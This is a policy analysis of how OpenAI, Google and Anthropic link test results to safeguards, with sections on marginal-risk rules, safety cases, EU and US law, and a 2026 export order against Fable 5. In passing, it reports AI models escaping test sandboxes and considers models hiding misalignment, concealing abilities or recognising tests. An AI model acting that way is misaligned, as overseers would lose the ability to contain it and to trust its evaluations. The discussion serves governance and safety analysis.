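Developers also consider whether harm can be repaired when deciding how much security is worthwhile. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks. It nevertheless recommends only moderate security for the weights, because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft. That argument depends on defenders patching quickly, which many volunteer projects and large companies have so far failed to do.

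#### Help with pathogens

A developer has good reason to block more requests in biology than in cybersecurity, because the human body can't be patched like software. Legitimate specialists are also fewer and usually belong to an institution, so they are easier to vet. Filtering training data is more promising for biology than for hacking because the dangerous knowledge is more specific. An attacker would need help over weeks or months, so monitoring accounts gives the developer several chances to notice the attempt.

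The choice also depends on which attacker the developer has in mind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

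Restrictions that stop a student may not stop such a team. It could pay for many accounts, hire people to find jailbreaks, and pass an identity check with real qualifications. Vetting therefore has to cover the project as well as the person. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Anthropic shut down several apparent attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons.

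#### Mass persuasion

A classifier is least useful here, because a persuasive message about vaccination can look the same whether a health agency or a fraudster sends it. The danger depends on who sends the message, whether it is honest and how many people receive it. Caps on volume, searches for linked accounts and rules against political manipulation address these factors more directly. Labels that record where content came from may also help, although a developer cannot make other websites display them.

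Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs in their policies on severe harm. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025, the company dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not meet these criteria. It still forbids customers from using its products for political manipulation, and argues that many of the problems with persuasion need a response from society as a whole.

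In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agrees that society has to respond but says this doesn't excuse OpenAI. Excluding persuasion does seem too simple, because persuasion may do its damage slowly, through millions of small effects that nobody can trace to one model. Criteria designed for sudden disasters would miss that damage however large it became.

Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to harm on a severe scale. Google thinks very costly security is less justified here because the harm would happen more slowly and social defences may be possible. OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation among the risk tiers in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*.

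### What the developers' own policies require

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a policy that links test results to protections. The versions discussed below are OpenAI's from April 2025, Google's from April 2026 and Anthropic's from July 2026.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thresholds | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research |
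| What crossing one requires | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | An assessment of the remaining risk before release, with a fuller safety argument at critical levels | Planned protections for each threshold, and regular public reports on risk |
| Who decides | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | "The appropriate governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
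| Effect of a competitor's model | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under three conditions | Google may count it as evidence that a release adds little risk | Anthropic may rely on it, but the decision may then need higher approval |

The strictest rule in the three policies is probably OpenAI's rule for Critical models. The company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 text does not specify these measures, but OpenAI promises in it to update the policy before any model reaches that level. With Astra, however, OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new security requirements. It apparently read the rule as a ban on unprotected development, which is reasonable but looser than the wording suggests.

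Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, although the company's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Without a threshold, outsiders have no written standard for judging that decision or a later decision to release a similar model.

Google requires measures against misuse only before external release, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for its own staff. Its separate rules for harm by the model itself do cover high-risk internal use. The distinction is sensible, but the 2026 escapes from OpenAI's test environments make it important which internal uses Google considers high-risk.

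#### Who can say no

At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, company leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. Google does not name the body that decides or describe its members, so it is hard to tell whether the people who assess a model's risk are independent of those who want to release it.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision. They must then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. These arrangements make it harder to hide a bad decision, but they give no one outside the company a general power to stop a release.

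### When a competitor has already released a similar model

A developer's safeguards achieve less if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. All three policies therefore consider marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what already exists.

OpenAI sets the clearest conditions for lowering its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

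These conditions prevent OpenAI from quietly copying a careless rival, but they still tie its standards to the rival's. If another company releases a dangerous model with no safeguards, even very weak safeguards would meet the requirement that OpenAI's be stronger. The condition on overall risk would then be the main constraint, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

Google's rule is more permissive. The company can take other public models into account whenever it assesses a release, and it does not have to announce this or keep its protections stronger than its competitors'. Google also argues that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. This is true of protections against misuse, but the argument is weaker for protections against Google's own agents, which could attack someone whether or not a competitor's agents could.

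Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because of this problem. The earlier version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. Anthropic fears that if careful developers pause and others continue, the least careful will set the pace. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

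Anthropic has retained some conditional promises. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed those protections. The promises do not cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one has weak protections, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case too.

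If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The report must also compare competitors' protections and acknowledge if the absolute risk is high. This check is useful because arguments about competitors are easy to make and hard for employees to oppose.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new policy's greater openness and prefers honesty about constraints to promises that the company would not keep. But it points out that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

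### Testing the model without and with its mitigations

A developer needs test results from before and after mitigation to make any of these decisions. Google measures the risk before mitigation, which it calls "inherent risk", to find out whether the model has reached a threshold. It then tests the model with its safeguards to estimate the residual risk.

Astra scored 2.4% on proof-of-concept exploits with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, and either result can mislead on its own. Someone who saw only the lower score might conclude that the model was harmless and that a theft of its weights would hardly matter, while someone who saw only the higher one might think that every customer could get expert hacking help from it.

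Two models can also look equally safe for different reasons. Suppose both complete 3% of harmful tasks with safeguards on, but with them off, one completes 5% and the other 90%. The first is safe mainly because it lacks the skill, so a jailbreak gives an attacker little extra help. The second is safe only while its safeguards hold, so it needs far better security, monitoring and testing.

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR AI argued in a 2025 position paper that companies should report both results. They found that leading developers rarely did so, and that published results were often too vague for policymakers to use. Disclosure has since improved, at least in the system cards for the strongest models of 2026.

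The test with safeguards has to include people or programs that try to defeat them. A low score on ordinary harmful requests shows only that the system stops users who give up after the first refusal. A developer should also run harmless requests through the same system to learn how much the safeguards interfere with them. It needs to repeat both tests after any major change, because a new tool can increase what the model can do, and a revised classifier can change what gets through.

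### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

A developer has to decide whether to release a model by arguing from the evidence, because no set of tests produces a number that settles the question. The most formal way to do this is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

OpenAI requires a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, connects each to specific protections, gives evidence that those protections work, and estimates the residual risk. For malicious users, the argument can be that they cannot extract the ability, that monitors will catch them before they do unacceptable damage, or that the people with access are trustworthy. Each claim needs different evidence. Jailbreak tests support the first claim, for example, but don't show whether a vetted customer is honest.

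For harm by the model itself, OpenAI may argue that the model cannot act alone, that its values or obedience would prevent harm, that overseers would stop it, or that it cannot reach the outside world. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began with an escape from a sandbox, shows that relying on the last claim is dangerous.

#### How much assurance is enough?

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the policy, objects that the policy's sections on safeguards set no required level of assurance. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, but the policy does not specify whether that means a 1% chance of failure or one in a million, so two honest reviewers could read the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. Google has the same difficulty and admits that its assessments often involve subjective judgement about what is proportionate.

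Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into a series of claims, each with a probability estimate in words, which lets critics challenge a particular step. For example, it argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and that if it did exist, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

The words still leave a great deal open. Ignoring other factors, the chance of catastrophe through this route is:

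chance of hidden misalignment × chance that the protections fail to prevent catastrophe

If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means a 75% chance of prevention, the remaining risk is 0.25%. If they mean 10% and 55%, it is 4.5%, or 18 times as high. These figures are illustrative, but both pairs are plausible readings of the words. Numerical ranges would show how much risk the company is asking others to accept, though they would not improve the evidence.

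Anthropic lists several ways its argument could fail, including that models may hide their abilities better, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. These possibilities would weaken several claims at once, so a developer should be careful about multiplying small probabilities together, because one mistake about the model could make all of them too low.

#### Outside assessments

Experts have long put scrutiny ahead of particular restrictions. In a 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, which included specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure and biological weapons, three measures stood out: reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that each would be effective in all four areas of risk the survey covered, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination.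 All three help people find out whether other measures work, but don't themselves block requests or remove abilities.

The following year, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The policies commonly lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear conditions for pausing development.

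The review measured written policies, so a company could score badly and still act carefully, or the reverse. Google and Anthropic have also revised their policies since, but neither new version sets a general numerical limit on acceptable risk, so one of the main criticisms still applies.

Anthropic's public safety goals show both the value and the weakness of self-assessment. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. Unlike most safety promises, the goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it, but Anthropic also chose the goal, ran the comparison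 and judged the result itself.

### What the law adds

In December 2026, European and Californian law required leading developers to manage and disclose severe risks, but neither specified which mitigation a developer must use for a given test result.

#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same four categories, so the Code may be one reason manipulation reappeared in the company's documents.

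A company that signs the Code agrees to define in advance what level of risk it will accept, to proceed only if the model meets that standard, and to send regulators a report on the model. The company still proposes the standard, but the European Commission's AI Office can question it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers that breach the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives a regulator a basis for challenging a weak argument before anyone is harmed.

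#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

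SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to ignore its own policy, but the company can still largely decide how strict that policy is. The law may even encourage vague promises, because specific ones are easier to break. A $1 million fine is also small compared with the revenue from a leading model, so publicity and lawsuits may deter companies more.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A fast report would help other companies more than a slow, complete one, especially if their own test environments share the flaw that caused the incident.

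The future of the state laws is uncertain. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. A single national standard would be simpler for developers, but if it replaced the state laws with weaker rules, the public would lose some of the few enforceable duties in the US.

#### Voluntary testing by the US government

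President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). According to CBS News, the order asks developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI submitted Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive".

The government had finished the detailed framework by early August, but was still keeping it confidential on 10 September. Companies do not have to publish the results or even reveal whether they took part. Some secrecy is justified, since a list of successful attacks would help attackers. The government has much less reason to hide the standards, and without them the public cannot tell whether a model passed a demanding test or an easy one.

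### The June 2026 order against Fable 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a private notice that a company needs an export licence. This began the export controls that kept Fable 5 off the market until 1 July. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could access the Fable and Mythos models. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

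Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic complied, but objected to a recall over a single narrow jailbreak. It argued that the same standard would halt almost every new release across the industry, because no developer can prevent all jailbreaks.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department lacked that power. One of the rules cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada went to court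 to overturn the order.

On 26 June, the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and restored access to it for Anthropic's foreign employees. It then lifted the order's remaining restrictions. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

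Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the department regularly uses such letters to restrict chip exports to China, but had never issued one this broad. It suggests that without wider safety rules for AI, the government may have no other tool. The order could stop a model overnight, but the government did not publish the evidence or say what repair would be sufficient, so other developers learned little about how to avoid a similar order.

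### Should companies make the choice?

The best argument for leaving the choice to companies is that they know their models and can act quickly. Anthropic changed its cyber and biology safeguards several times in three months, while a law specifying the right classifier would have been out of date before it took effect. Companies also have a reason not to block too much, because frustrated customers leave. A regulator blamed for disasters but not for lost research might restrict far more than necessary, and the June order shows how blunt government action can be.

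A developer that releases a model collects the revenue, while much of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Competition makes this worse, because even a company that wants to wait may expect its rivals to go ahead. The companies largely concede these problems. Anthropic thinks the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for legislation. CBS News reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

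These arguments favour splitting the decision between the developer and a government. The developer is usually better placed to choose between a classifier, a sandbox and a vetting programme, and to adjust them as attacks change, but it has no special authority to decide how much pandemic risk the public should accept. A government could set that limit, and independent testers with access to the model with and without its safeguards could check whether the developer has stayed within it.

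Such a system would need testers whose income does not depend on the developers, and a regulator with enough technical staff to understand the evidence. It would also need a quick appeals process, so that a company could challenge a mistaken order before its customers lost access to the model for weeks. Anthropic has said that it supports a government power to block unsafe releases if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Neither the June order nor a system in which the company that built the model has the final say meets that description.
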